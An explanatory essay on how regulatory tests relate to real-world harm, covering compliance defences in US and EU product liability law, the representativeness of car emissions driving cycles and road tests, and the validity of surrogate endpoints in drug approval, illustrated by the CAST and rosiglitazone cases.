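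A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result for a medicine in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine, and a physician assistant injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan into her vein. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. Giving the drug by drip almost entirely avoids this danger. The FDA-approved label warned of the danger but not specifically of the risk of direct injection. The trial judge told the jurors that they could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA rules, but that it did not prove the warnings were adequate. The jurors awarded Levine $7.4 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to three.

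The justices rejected Wyeth's argument that it could not obey both the FDA and the jury. After at least 20 earlier amputations, Wyeth could have strengthened its warning under an FDA rule that lets manufacturers make such a change first and seek approval afterwards, and it had no clear evidence that the agency would have rejected the change. Wyeth also argued that juries should not second-guess an expert agency. The justices answered that Congress had never written a pre-emption clause for prescription drugs, even when it wrote one for medical devices.

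That difference in the statutes explains most of the gap between *Riegel* and *Wyeth*. Some of the rest is because Wyeth could improve its warning on its own, while Medtronic needed permission to change its catheter. It also mattered in *Wyeth* that the FDA had given the risk of direct injection no more than passing attention. In *Riegel*, approval of the device as a whole was enough, so the immunity can extend to a hazard that nobody at the FDA considered.

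### The European presumption

The EU's presumption of conformity applies only to what the harmonised standard covers, and authorities can rebut it. Under the EU's general rules on consumer product safety, authorities can restrict or recall a product that meets the standard if they have evidence that it is dangerous. A member state or the European Parliament can also object that the standard itself is inadequate, and the Commission can then limit or withdraw its listing.

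The presumption mainly protects a product's access to the market. *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, tested whether it also protects a supplier in a private lawsuit. James Elliott had built a youth centre in Ireland on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt, and the building cracked. Keating Chambers' *James Elliott Construction Ltd v Irish Asphalt* reports that the Irish High Court accepted the builder's explanation that the stone had swelled with moisture, a process called pyrite heave. Repairs cost €1.6 million, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-613/14, James Elliott Construction*. The contract required the stone to meet an Irish standard based on a European harmonised one, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had to judge the stone only by the standard's own tests, at the time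 of supply.

The EU judges first decided that they could interpret harmonised standards. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, regards this as opening the way to closer judicial involvement in standards. The judges then held that the standard did not bind the Irish court on how or when to establish whether the stone met the contract. The presumption that the stone was fit for use did not bind that court either when it applied Ireland's ordinary law on the quality of goods. The law on construction products required *governments* to presume that such stone was fit for use and not to obstruct its sale, but it did not take away a buyer's right to complain about a cracked building.

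Injured people, but not disappointed buyers, can rely on EU product liability law. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

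Under the directive, if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that it is defective, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. Meeting every rule does not create the opposite presumption, and the court considers the safety requirements along with everything else. A manufacturer has a defence if obeying a legal requirement *caused* the defect, for example if a regulation prescribed a material that turned out to be toxic. A hazard that a test missed would rarely qualify for this defence, because the law did not oblige the manufacturer to leave it in place. Following a voluntary standard probably wouldn't qualify either.

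The directive also covers software, whether supplied on a device or through the cloud, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The preamble to the final draft, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), includes AI systems and treats their providers as manufacturers. A manufacturer of an ordinary product can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within the manufacturer's control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A program that passed its tests on release can therefore become defective later because its manufacturer failed to supply safety updates.

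### A hazard the test misses

Suppose a product passes every required test, but the manufacturer's own trials show that it can cause serious injury after a year of ordinary use. No required test lasts that long. The manufacturer sells the product without a warning, and someone is hurt.

| Product | Effect of passing | Can the injured person's claim proceed? |
|---|---|---|
| US car | Permission and evidence | Yes, unless the regulator deliberately protected the choice of that design |
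| US device with premarket approval | Permission and broad immunity | Not for an unsafe design or label, but possibly for a breach of FDA rules |
| US device cleared as equivalent | Permission and evidence | Generally yes |
| US prescription drug | Permission and evidence | Yes, for failure to warn, unless the FDA would clearly have rejected the warning |
| EU product under the new directive | Access to the market, and one factor in court | Yes |

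An American jury would probably give great weight to the manufacturer's knowledge when deciding whether it was negligent. The manufacturer would also have to recall the cars, because its duty to fix known safety defects applies even to cars that meet every standard. In the EU, a claimant need not prove what the manufacturer knew, but that knowledge defeats the defence that science could not yet have revealed the defect. A claimant with a plausible case can also ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the trial results.

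The patient with the approved device is in the weakest position. The manufacturer must tell the FDA about new studies, deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, and the agency must withdraw approval if it finds the device unsafe. If the manufacturer hid its results, the patient might sue over that breach, since the *Riegel* majority did not bar claims that "parallel" federal rules. If it reported everything and the FDA did nothing, the patient may have no claim, even though the manufacturer knew of the hazard.

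### Should passing be a defence?

Supporters of a compliance defence argue that it makes the law more predictable. Juries in different states can reach opposite verdicts on the same design, while a manufacturer has to build one product for all of them. Supporters also argue that regulators see more of the relevant facts. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Riegel* that a jury sees the person a device injured but not the patients it helped, who are not in court. Another argument is that extra warnings can do harm, and WLF's *Wyeth v. Levine*, a page from the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that sided with Wyeth, refers to examples of such "overwarning". Justice Stephen Breyer, who voted for Levine, noted the argument that lawsuits can make drugs too expensive for the sick.

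The main argument against the defence is that it turns a minimum standard into a maximum. In *Williamson*, the department had encouraged manufacturers to fit shoulder belts beside aisles where they would not block the way. With immunity, a manufacturer could ignore that advice without risking liability. Regulators also miss hazards. The *Wyeth* majority pointed out that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, that manufacturers know more about their own products, and that lawsuits uncover unknown hazards.

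Much of this disagreement depends on whether the regulator examined the hazard. Deferring to experts makes sense when they have weighed a danger against a benefit and explained their decision, but much less sense when they never considered the danger. Predictability is also a weak reason to protect a manufacturer that knew about the danger and did not disclose it. A narrower defence, covering only hazards that the manufacturer disclosed and the regulator expressly accepted, would keep most of the benefits and reward disclosure. The same condition could apply to the safe harbours that some have proposed for AI developers. The narrower defence would still depend on regulators having time to read what they receive. Wyeth sent the FDA revised wording for its warning on arterial injection in 1988, and the agency took eight years to tell the company to keep the old text.

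## Representativeness: driving cycles and real roads

A car emits more pollution when the engine is cold, when the driver accelerates hard and when the air conditioning is on, so a limit in grams per mile means little unless the law also specifies how to drive the car during the test. Regulators do this with a *driving cycle*, a schedule that sets the car's speed for every second of the test.

In the laboratory the car stands still while its driven wheels turn a set of rollers, called a *chassis dynamometer*. The rollers resist the wheels to imitate the car's weight and the drag of air and tyres. A driver uses the pedals to match the required speed shown on a display. Equipment dilutes the exhaust with background air and collects it in a bag. Technicians then measure the concentration of each pollutant and convert it into grams per mile. In the standard test of the US Environmental Protection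 Agency (EPA), which regulates car exhaust, the room stays between 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit (20 to 30 degrees Celsius), according to the agency's *Proposed Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* (1995).

### A Los Angeles commute becomes a federal test

The American cycle began as a real drive. In the mid-1960s, employees of California's Vehicle Pollution Laboratory recorded their commutes in a 1964 Chevrolet fitted with instruments. By trial and error, the laboratory found a 12-mile street route nearby with the same mix of engine speeds and loads. EPA's *Final Technical Report on Aggressive Driving Behavior* (1995) describes how this route, the "LA4", became a test. In 1970 six EPA drivers drove the route in a 1969 Chevrolet. Speed varied much more in one drive than in the others, and EPA discarded it. The other five were surprisingly similar, so EPA chose the one whose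 duration was closest to the average.

EPA then cut several stretches between stops from the recording to match the average Los Angeles trip of about 7.5 miles. The belt-driven dynamometers of the time could not handle speed changes faster than 3.3 miles per hour per second, so EPA reduced the rate wherever the Chevrolet had exceeded that limit. A car accelerating at the limit needs 18 seconds to go from 0 to 60 miles per hour. *Development of the Federal Urban Driving Schedule* (Kruse and Huls, 1973) reported that the finished schedule covers 7.46 miles in 1,372 seconds, at an average of 19.6 miles per hour. Its top speed is just under 57 miles per hour.

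EPA checked that the shortened cycle produced much the same emissions as the full route, and the correlation was very high. But this showed only that the short version represented the long one well. Discarding the most uneven drive and capping the acceleration had both removed harder driving, and nobody had yet measured how common such driving was on American roads.

The cycle has been the standard for certifying cars since the 1972 model year. From 1975 the test also included a ten-minute stop with the engine off and a repeat of the first 505 seconds, to capture a warm start as well as a cold one. This sequence is the core of the *Federal Test Procedure*, or FTP. The calculation weights the cold start at 0.43 and the warm start at 0.57, according to Transport Policy's *US: Light-duty: FTP-75*. These weights reflect an assumption about how people use their cars. EPA's *Dynamometer Drive Schedules*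 still lists the original schedule as "the city test".

### What drivers were really doing

In 1990 Congress told EPA to review its tests so that they would "reflect the actual current driving conditions under which motor vehicles are used". The wording, which EPA's *Final Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* (1996) reproduces, mentions fuel, temperature, acceleration and altitude. It comes close to requiring by law that the tests be representative, whereas the 1966 Act on vehicle safety had required objectivity.

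EPA soon found that it knew very little about how people drove. In 1992 it studied the question with manufacturers and the California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator. Researchers put recorders in 395 privately owned vehicles in Baltimore, Spokane and Atlanta. In Baltimore, Spokane and Los Angeles, patrol cars also followed traffic and measured its speed with lasers.

Nearly 13 percent of driving time in the three cities with recorders fell outside the cycle's combinations of speed and acceleration. Drivers spent slightly more than 7 percent of their time above 60 miles per hour, a speed the cycle never reaches, and the fastest went above 95. EPA also calculated *specific power*, roughly twice the speed multiplied by the acceleration, as a measure of how hard the engine works. It peaked at 192 (in miles per hour squared per second) on the cycle and at 723 on the road.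 The averages were much closer, at 38.6 on the cycle and 47.0 on the road, so a cycle can seem to represent driving fairly and still omit the moments that strain an engine most.

Those moments mattered because manufacturers had programmed engine computers to inject more fuel under heavy load than the available air could burn. This *commanded enrichment* gave extra power and cooled the engine and the catalytic converter, but it sent carbon monoxide and unburned fuel out of the exhaust. EPA suggested that manufacturers hadn't calibrated their engines to control emissions at these loads because the test never reached them. California's regulator tested ten cars in 1990 and calculated that adding one 16-second burst of acceleration to the FTP could double the carbon monoxide result.

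A simple calculation shows how a small share of driving can dominate the total. Suppose a car emits 60 milligrams of a pollutant per kilometre inside the cycle's range and 600 outside it, and covers 20 percent of its distance outside:

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 600 = 48 + 120 = 168 mg/km

The car's real average is 2.8 times its test result, and 71 percent of its emissions come from driving that the test does not cover. Cutting the emissions inside the test's range to zero would still leave the average at 120. Halving the emissions outside it would lower the average to 108 but leave the test result unchanged, so the manufacturer would have no regulatory reason to do it.

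The real gap was smaller for most pollutants. EPA built three new cycles from segments of recorded driving and ran eight vehicles over them with warm engines. Actual driving produced 2.8 grams more carbon monoxide per mile than the old cycle, 0.083 grams more nitrogen oxides (NOx, which irritate the lungs and help form smog) and 0.043 grams more hydrocarbons other than methane. The limits for new cars at the time were 3.4, 0.4 and 0.25 grams, but they apply to a test that includes a cold start, so the figures are not directly comparable. Eight vehicles is also a small sample. In a larger programme, the manufacturers found broadly similar carbon monoxide results and considerably more NOx.

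Fast, aggressive driving accounted for 58 percent of the extra carbon monoxide but only 31 percent of the extra NOx. The largest share of the extra NOx, 46 percent, came from the "remnant" cycle, which covered ordinary driving at speeds and accelerations mostly like those in the old test. EPA had not expected this. One difference was that real drivers vary their speed more from second to second than the test's smooth speed trace does. The calculation above, which divides driving into "inside" and "outside" the tested range, therefore makes the test look more representative than it was, because a car can emit more than its official figure even when its speed and acceleration both lie within that range.

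Conditions other than driving style also affected emissions. The FTP simulated air conditioning by adding a little resistance to the rollers while the air conditioner stayed off. When manufacturers tested eight vehicles in a climate chamber with the air conditioning on, NOx on the city cycle rose by 0.205 grams per mile, more than twice the gap EPA attributed to driving behaviour. Air conditioning use was common in summer, and drivers in Phoenix used it 77 percent of the time on days that peaked between 90 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit.

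The test also included only two lengths of stop, ten minutes and at least twelve hours. Nearly 40 percent of stops in Baltimore lasted between ten minutes and two hours, long enough for the catalytic converter to cool and stop working well. After an hour's stop, hydrocarbon emissions were about seven times as high as after ten minutes.

### The supplemental tests of 1996

EPA kept the old cycle and added two tests in October 1996. The first, *US06*, covers aggressive driving. It lasts about ten minutes and reaches 80 miles per hour, with accelerations more than twice as hard as the old dynamometers allowed. The second, *SC03*, represents the start of a trip with the air conditioning running, normally in a chamber that reproduces a hot day. EPA also required dynamometers that simulate road forces more accurately. The old ones held each tyre between two small rollers and tended to put too little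 load on the engine.

The final rule was narrower than the proposal. EPA had wanted a 60-minute stop before the start-up test but settled on ten minutes, so the test did not cover starts after longer stops, such as a long shopping trip or an hour in a restaurant. EPA also lowered its estimate of the emission cuts from cars and light trucks, from 18 to 11 percent for carbon monoxide and from 14 to 9 percent for NOx.

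EPA did not add hills to the test. When it simulated a 2 percent gradient on three vehicles, carbon monoxide rose by an average of 3.2 grams per mile, more than the gap it had found for driving behaviour. But the gyroscope data from its patrol cars were too poor to show how people drive on hills, so EPA could not say how often the effect occurred. A regulator that needs evidence to add a condition will tend to leave out conditions that are hard to measure, even if their effect is large.

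The new requirements took effect in stages between the 2000 and 2004 model years, so it took 14 years for Congress's instruction to apply to every car and light truck. EPA chose to extend the existing level of control to more kinds of driving without reconsidering how strict the limits were. It expected most manufacturers to comply by reprogramming their engines. If that was right, much of the extra pollution could have been prevented cheaply, and continued largely because no test measured it.

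### Europe's gentler cycle

European engineers built the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) from steady accelerations, long stretches at constant speed and regular stops, rather than from a recorded journey. The cycle repeated an urban pattern four times, then moved to a faster section that reached 120 kilometres per hour for about ten seconds. In the urban part, the car took 26 seconds to go from rest to 50 kilometres per hour, which is slow enough to hold up traffic at a green light.

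The protocol also allowed some leeway. The driver could deviate from the prescribed speed by up to 2 kilometres per hour and from the prescribed timing by up to one second. The laboratory could be between 20 and 30 degrees Celsius, which is warmer than most of Europe for most of the year, and a warm engine uses less fuel. A manufacturer could declare an official carbon dioxide (CO2) figure lower than the measured one, as long as the measurement was no more than 4 percent above it, so a car that emitted 104 grams per kilometre in the test could be sold with an official figure of 100 grams.

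The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared official fuel consumption figures with records from motorists and company fleets. In 2001, cars used about 8 percent more fuel on the road than in the test. By 2017 the gap was close to 40 percent. An unrepresentative cycle explains why there was a gap, but it can't alone explain why the gap grew, because the cycle barely changed during those years. Cars and the way manufacturers tested them must have changed. A stop-start system, for example, saves a lot of fuel in a test where the car stands still for almost a quarter of the time, but much less on an open road.

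In September 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), whose cycle engineers built from driving data collected in several countries. It is longer, faster and less regular:

| Cycle | Duration (seconds) | Average speed (km/h) | Top speed (km/h) | Hardest acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US city cycle (LA4) | 1,372 | 32 | 91 | 1.5 |
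| US06 | 596 | 78 | 129 | 3.8 |
| NEDC | 1,180 | 34 | 120 | 1.0 |
| WLTP | 1,800 | 47 | 131 | about 1.6 |

The WLTP also tightened the rules around the cycle. The laboratory runs the test at 23 degrees and then corrects the CO2 result to 14 degrees, which is closer to the European average temperature. The gap narrowed sharply at first but then began to widen again. For petrol and diesel cars in Germany, the same research organisation put it at about 8 percent for 2018 models and 14 percent for 2022 models.

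New EU cars now carry a fuel-consumption monitor that records how much fuel and electricity the car uses over its life, so researchers no longer have to rely on volunteers' fuel records. Using the first large set of readings, from cars registered in 2021, the European Commission found that petrol cars used about 24 percent more fuel than their official figures and diesels about 18 percent more. These gaps are larger than the German estimates, although the two samples cover different cars and drivers.

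Plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that owners can charge from the mains, were far worse. On the road, their CO2 emissions averaged about three and a half times the official figures. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, calculated from the same kind of official data that the ratio was almost five for cars registered in 2023.

The official figure for a plug-in hybrid depends mainly on the share of its distance that the law assumes the owner will drive on electricity, and much less on the speed trace. Suppose such a car emits nothing on battery power and 150 grams of CO2 per kilometre on its engine. If the law assumes 80 percent electric driving, the official figure is 30 grams. If owners actually drive 30 percent on electricity, the car emits 105 grams, which is 3.5 times the official figure, even though the laboratory measured everything correctly. Since 2025 the EU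 has assumed a smaller electric share when approving new vehicle types. This should bring official figures closer to real emissions, but laboratory tests still can't measure how often owners charge their cars.

### Taking the instruments onto the road

For harmful pollutants, Europe also introduced a test on real roads. In *real driving emissions* (RDE) testing, a technician attaches a portable gas analyser and flow meter to the exhaust, and someone drives the car in ordinary traffic without following a set speed trace. The EU had begun work on the test before Volkswagen's emissions cheating became public in 2015, because portable instruments had repeatedly measured far more NOx than laboratory tests had. In a comparison of 15 new diesel models published in 2014, on-road NOx emissions averaged about seven times the legal limit. RDE became compulsory for new types of car in September 2017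 and for all new cars two years later.

A road test still needs limits, because the result depends heavily on how and where the tester drives. The original rules required a trip of 90 to 120 minutes, divided roughly equally between urban, rural and motorway speeds, with at least 16 kilometres of each. They also limited altitude, climbing and air temperature. To check driving style, the tester multiplies speed by acceleration for each second, much as EPA did in its surveys. The trip does not count if the highest values exceed a ceiling, which indicates aggressive driving. A separate minimum excludes unnaturally gentle driving. For parts of the trip in harsher but still permitted conditions, such as light frost, the tester divides the emissions by 1.6 before comparing them with the limit.

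RDE's main advantage is that engineers cannot know the exact sequence of speeds in advance, so the pollution controls have to work across the whole permitted range. But the same car can give different results on two valid trips because of wind, traffic, hills or the driver's habits, and portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones. The American judges who rejected the crash-test dummy in 1972 wanted a test that gave identical results under identical conditions, but conditions on a public road never repeat exactly. RDE is a good way to find cars that pollute heavily outside the laboratory, but it does not reliably separate a car just under the limit from one just over it.

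The EU therefore tests cars both in the laboratory and on the road. The laboratory test still provides the official fuel and CO2 figures, because buyers and tax offices need comparable numbers. The road test checks whether pollution control works in traffic. Using both is sensible, but lawmakers must then decide how far a road result may exceed the limit before a car fails.

### Conformity factors and the Paris case

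The Commission responded with a *conformity factor*, a number by which it multiplied the legal limit for the road test. The European Parliament and the Council had set the Euro 6 limit for diesel cars at 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. In 2016 the Commission set a temporary factor of 2.1, to be followed by 1.5 from 2020. A diesel could therefore emit 2.1 × 80 = 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road and still pass. The imaginary car above happens to average the same amount, so it could have met the new road limit exactly, even with emissions ten times higher outside the old test range.

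The Commission had two reasons for the factor. Portable instruments have a margin of error, and manufacturers needed time to redesign their cars. A regulator can fairly estimate the margin of error, but giving manufacturers time was a decision to accept more pollution for a few years in exchange for lower costs. By combining the two in one number, the Commission made a political concession look like a technical correction. Its later figures support this reading. The factor fell from 2.1 to 1.43 and then, for the newest types from 2023, to 1.1. Instruments improved in the meantime, but hardly enough to explain a fall in the allowance from 110 percent to 10 percent.

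Three cities with polluted air, Paris, Brussels and Madrid, challenged the factors at the EU's General Court, which hears such cases first. They won in December 2018. The judges held that the NOx limit was an essential part of a law made by Parliament and the Council, and that cars had to meet it in real driving as well as in the laboratory. The Commission had the power to write the test procedure, but by multiplying the limit it had in effect changed the law. The court annulled the factors but left them in place for up to a year so that the institutions could respond.

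The cities also had to show *standing*, the right to bring the case, which meant that the Commission's rule had to affect them directly. They argued that EU law stopped them from banning cars that had passed the test. The General Court agreed, but in January 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, disagreed. It read the relevant law as preventing governments from obstructing the sale and use of new cars on emissions grounds, and found that this did not limit a city's power to regulate traffic to protect its air. The cities therefore had no standing, and the Court of Justice set aside the 2018 judgment.

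The Court of Justice never ruled on whether the Commission had the power to set the factors, so its decision does not show that they were lawful. The decision also makes it hard to see which member of the public could challenge a test that is too lenient, if the mayor of a city with polluted air can't. Car makers, by contrast, are well placed to challenge a test that is too strict for them, as they did in *Chrysler*.

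### Where Euro 7 stands

The next standard, Euro 7, has applied to new types of car and van since 29 November 2026 and will apply to all new cars and vans from 29 November 2027, according to the European Parliament's summary. Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026) reported that the standard focuses on brakes, tyres and batteries rather than the exhaust. It keeps the Euro 6 exhaust limits for cars and vans, as CarAdvice's *European Union formally passes strict Euro 7 emissions rules into law* explained, but is stricter about solid particles. Laboratories must now count particles down to 10 nanometres across instead of 23.

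The European Union's Euro 7 law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), keeps the WLTP for laboratory tests and RDE for road tests. On conformity factors, it comes close to what the General Court had demanded. Road results for cars and vans must be below the Euro 7 limits themselves, according to MarkLines' *The details of Ricardo EMLEG*, a trade account of the draft technical rules. For lorries and buses, the regulation sets the factor at 1.0 but has a looser limit on the road, 260 milligrams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, than in the laboratory, where it is 200. There is still an allowance for road driving, but Parliament and the Council have now adopted it openly as part of the limits.

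According to the preamble to the regulation, road tests should have as few restrictions as possible, be based on "normal driving" and exclude "biased driving". These aims conflict, because every rule that excludes biased driving also narrows the range of conditions in which a car has to meet the emissions limits. Without such rules, somebody has to judge what is normal.

Euro 7 also requires an on-board monitor that detects when a car's emissions exceed the limits, reports this outside the car and prompts the owner to get repairs. If the sensors prove accurate and durable, regulators will be able to see how a model performs in everyday use, including on hills and in traffic jams that no test included. The exhaust limits apply for eight years or 160,000 kilometres, whichever comes first. For another two years or 40,000 kilometres, the car may emit up to 1.2 times the limits for gases.

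The EU has gone back to a fixed cycle for brake dust. Until the end of 2029, most new cars may shed up to 7 milligrams of fine brake particles per kilometre, and battery-electric cars up to 3, measured over a standard schedule of driving and braking. Tyres are to be tested with a method that reflects wear in real use, but the table of tyre limits in the 2024 regulation is blank.

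## Validity: drug approval by surrogate endpoint

An exhaust test may use an unrealistic drive, but it measures the pollutants that the law limits. Many drug trials do not directly measure what patients care about, which is how long and how well they live. A trial may enrol typical patients and examine them accurately, yet record only their cholesterol or the size of their tumours. *Validity* is the degree to which a test measures the harm or benefit it stands for. A *surrogate endpoint* is a laboratory or imaging measurement that researchers use in place of how patients feel, function or survive. It is valid only if a drug's effect on the measurement reliably predicts its effect on those outcomes.

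### "Substantial evidence"

Until 1962, an American drug company had to show the FDA only that a new drug was safe. Officials could doubt that a drug worked and still have to let the company sell it. This happened with Lutrexin, which its maker recommended for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and period pain. The FDA told the company that its studies were too poorly controlled to support these claims, but let the application take effect. The Supreme Court recounted this history in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973; reproduced on FindLaw).

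In 1962, Congress required the FDA to refuse any drug without "substantial evidence" that it would have the effect its label claimed. The change followed long hearings on the drug industry and the discovery that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The U.S. Code defines substantial evidence as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the claimed effect.

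The new standard also covered drugs already on the market. Expert panels examined about 16,500 claims for some 4,000 drugs and found that 70 percent lacked substantial evidence. Only 434 drugs were effective for all their claimed uses. The company that made Lutrexin first defended it with a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter.

In 1970 the FDA turned the statutory phrase into rules for designing trials. A company needed a written protocol, a sound method of choosing patients, precautions against bias, a comparison with a control group and a suitable statistical analysis. The FDA would no longer consider isolated case reports. The Supreme Court approved of this strictness in the Lutrexin case, because the 1962 hearings had shown that physicians' beliefs, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous".

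Under the current rule, *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, a trial should separate a drug's effect from other influences, such as natural recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation. Investigators usually assign patients to the drug or the control at random, so that the two groups are alike at the start. *Blinding*, or hiding who receives which treatment, keeps hopes and expectations from affecting the results. The rule also requires "well-defined and reliable" methods of assessing how patients respond.

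These rules make the comparison fair but do not specify which outcome to compare. A perfectly randomised and blinded trial can show that a drug lowers blood sugar without showing whether it prevents heart attacks. The choice of endpoint largely decides what "effective" means. The FDA can require that a drug's effect be clinically meaningful, a power that a federal appeals court upheld in 1986. For many diseases, though, the agency accepts a change in a surrogate endpoint as meaningful enough.

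### Where effectiveness meets safety

The statute treats safety and effectiveness as separate grounds for refusing a drug. The FDA must refuse a drug if the company has not tested its safety adequately or if the tests do not show that it is safe. The FDA must also refuse a safe drug if there is too little evidence that it works.

Officials weigh safety and effectiveness together when they decide whether to approve a drug. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, calls proof of effectiveness "necessary but not sufficient". Every drug has adverse effects, so "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks in the use the label describes, and a more dangerous drug needs a larger and more certain benefit.

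A surrogate makes this weighing harder, because officials must set actual harms against a predicted benefit. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) point out in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that surrogates predict a treatment's benefits but not its risks. A trial that counts deaths captures both, because it includes deaths caused by the drug as well as by the disease. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Four later trials found no gain in survival, partly because the treatment caused deaths, and the FDA withdrew its approval for that use in 2011.

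### What makes a surrogate valid

A measurement can predict illness without being a good target for treatment. Smokers with stained fingers have a high risk of lung cancer, but cleaning their fingers does not lower that risk. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that experts define surrogates in slightly different ways but agree that correlation is not enough. The treatment has to change the outcome through the surrogate.

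In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice gave a strict version of this condition. Let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, such as death. Prentice's main criterion is:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The surrogate must help to predict the outcome. Once its value is known, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve the prediction.

Suppose an illness kills 2 percent of patients whose blood reading is normal and 6 percent of those whose reading is abnormal. A new drug makes the reading normal in many more patients. In the last column of this table, the drug also damages the heart, which adds five percentage points to everyone's risk of death.

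| Per 1,000 patients | Placebo | Drug with no other effect | Drug that also harms the heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reading | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| Deaths among those with a normal reading | 4 (2%) | 16 (2%) | 56 (7%) |
| Deaths among those with an abnormal reading | 48 (6%) | 12 (6%) | 22 (11%) |
| All deaths | 52 | 28 | 78 |

The harmful drug quadruples the number of normal readings but raises deaths by half. The reading fails Prentice's criterion because a patient with a normal reading has a 2 percent risk of death on placebo and a 7 percent risk on the drug. A doctor who saw only patients taking the drug would still be reassured, since those with normal readings do better than the rest. The doctor would discover the mistake only by comparing them with untreated patients.

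The criterion is hard to use because checking it requires trials that record both the surrogate and the true outcome, which are the long trials that surrogates are meant to avoid. Statisticians therefore often pool many trials to see whether drugs with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol, which contributes to blocked arteries, has enough evidence of this kind for the FDA to accept it as a surrogate in regular approvals.

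Even a surrogate that has predicted outcomes for earlier drugs can fail for a drug that works differently. Pfizer's torcetrapib lowered LDL cholesterol by about a quarter and greatly raised HDL, the "good" kind. In a trial of 15,000 people that Pfizer stopped in 2006, 93 people on torcetrapib died, compared with 59 in the control group. The drug also raised blood pressure, which a cholesterol test does not measure. A surrogate can fail in this way without anyone cheating, although some would see it as a form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it.

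### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These beats were a known risk factor for death, and doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress them (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*). Because extra beats can precede a fatal disturbance of rhythm, doctors expected that suppressing them would reduce deaths. Trials in the 1970s and 1980s were too small to show whether it did, according to Wiki Journal Club. Some doctors were so confident in the treatment that they thought it unethical to give patients a placebo.

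The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to enroll 4,400. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes an unusual first stage in which doctors openly tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those who responded. The trial then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, without telling them or their doctors which. The main outcome was sudden cardiac death.

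In April 1989 the organisers stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. Echt and colleagues later reported on 1,498 patients, whom the trial had followed for ten months on average:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
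| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. They more than doubled deaths from disturbed rhythm, which doctors had prescribed them to prevent. The trial's first stage had selected patients in whom the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, the surrogate endpoint, so a failure to suppress them could not explain the deaths.

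Ordinary medical practice would probably not have revealed the problem. Fainting, new heart attacks and other non-fatal events were as common on placebo as on the drugs, so doctors had no early warning. Patients' heart tracings improved, and if a patient died, the damaged heart was an obvious explanation. Echt and colleagues could not explain how the drugs had killed people.

The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, under a new protocol. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a 1992 paper, says the organisers now looked for patients at greater risk of serious rhythm disturbances, who might benefit more. They stopped this part too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

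### Rosiglitazone and the heart

The FDA approved rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. The usual measure is HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin that has sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over about three months. Lowering it helps protect the eyes and kidneys. But many people with type 2 diabetes die of heart disease, and HbA1c is a much less reliable predictor of a drug's effect on the heart.

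In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43 percent higher with rosiglitazone. The evidence was thin, with 86 heart attacks among patients taking the drug and 72 in the somewhat smaller comparison groups. Most of the trials were short and not designed to study heart attacks. A larger trial by the manufacturer found no clear increase in heart attacks but confirmed that the drug raised the risk of heart failure. The FDA severely restricted rosiglitazone in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a review of that trial.

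Rosiglitazone is therefore a less certain case than CAST. The clearer failure was that eight years after the drug's approval, when it was widely used for diabetes, nobody could say with confidence whether it caused heart attacks.

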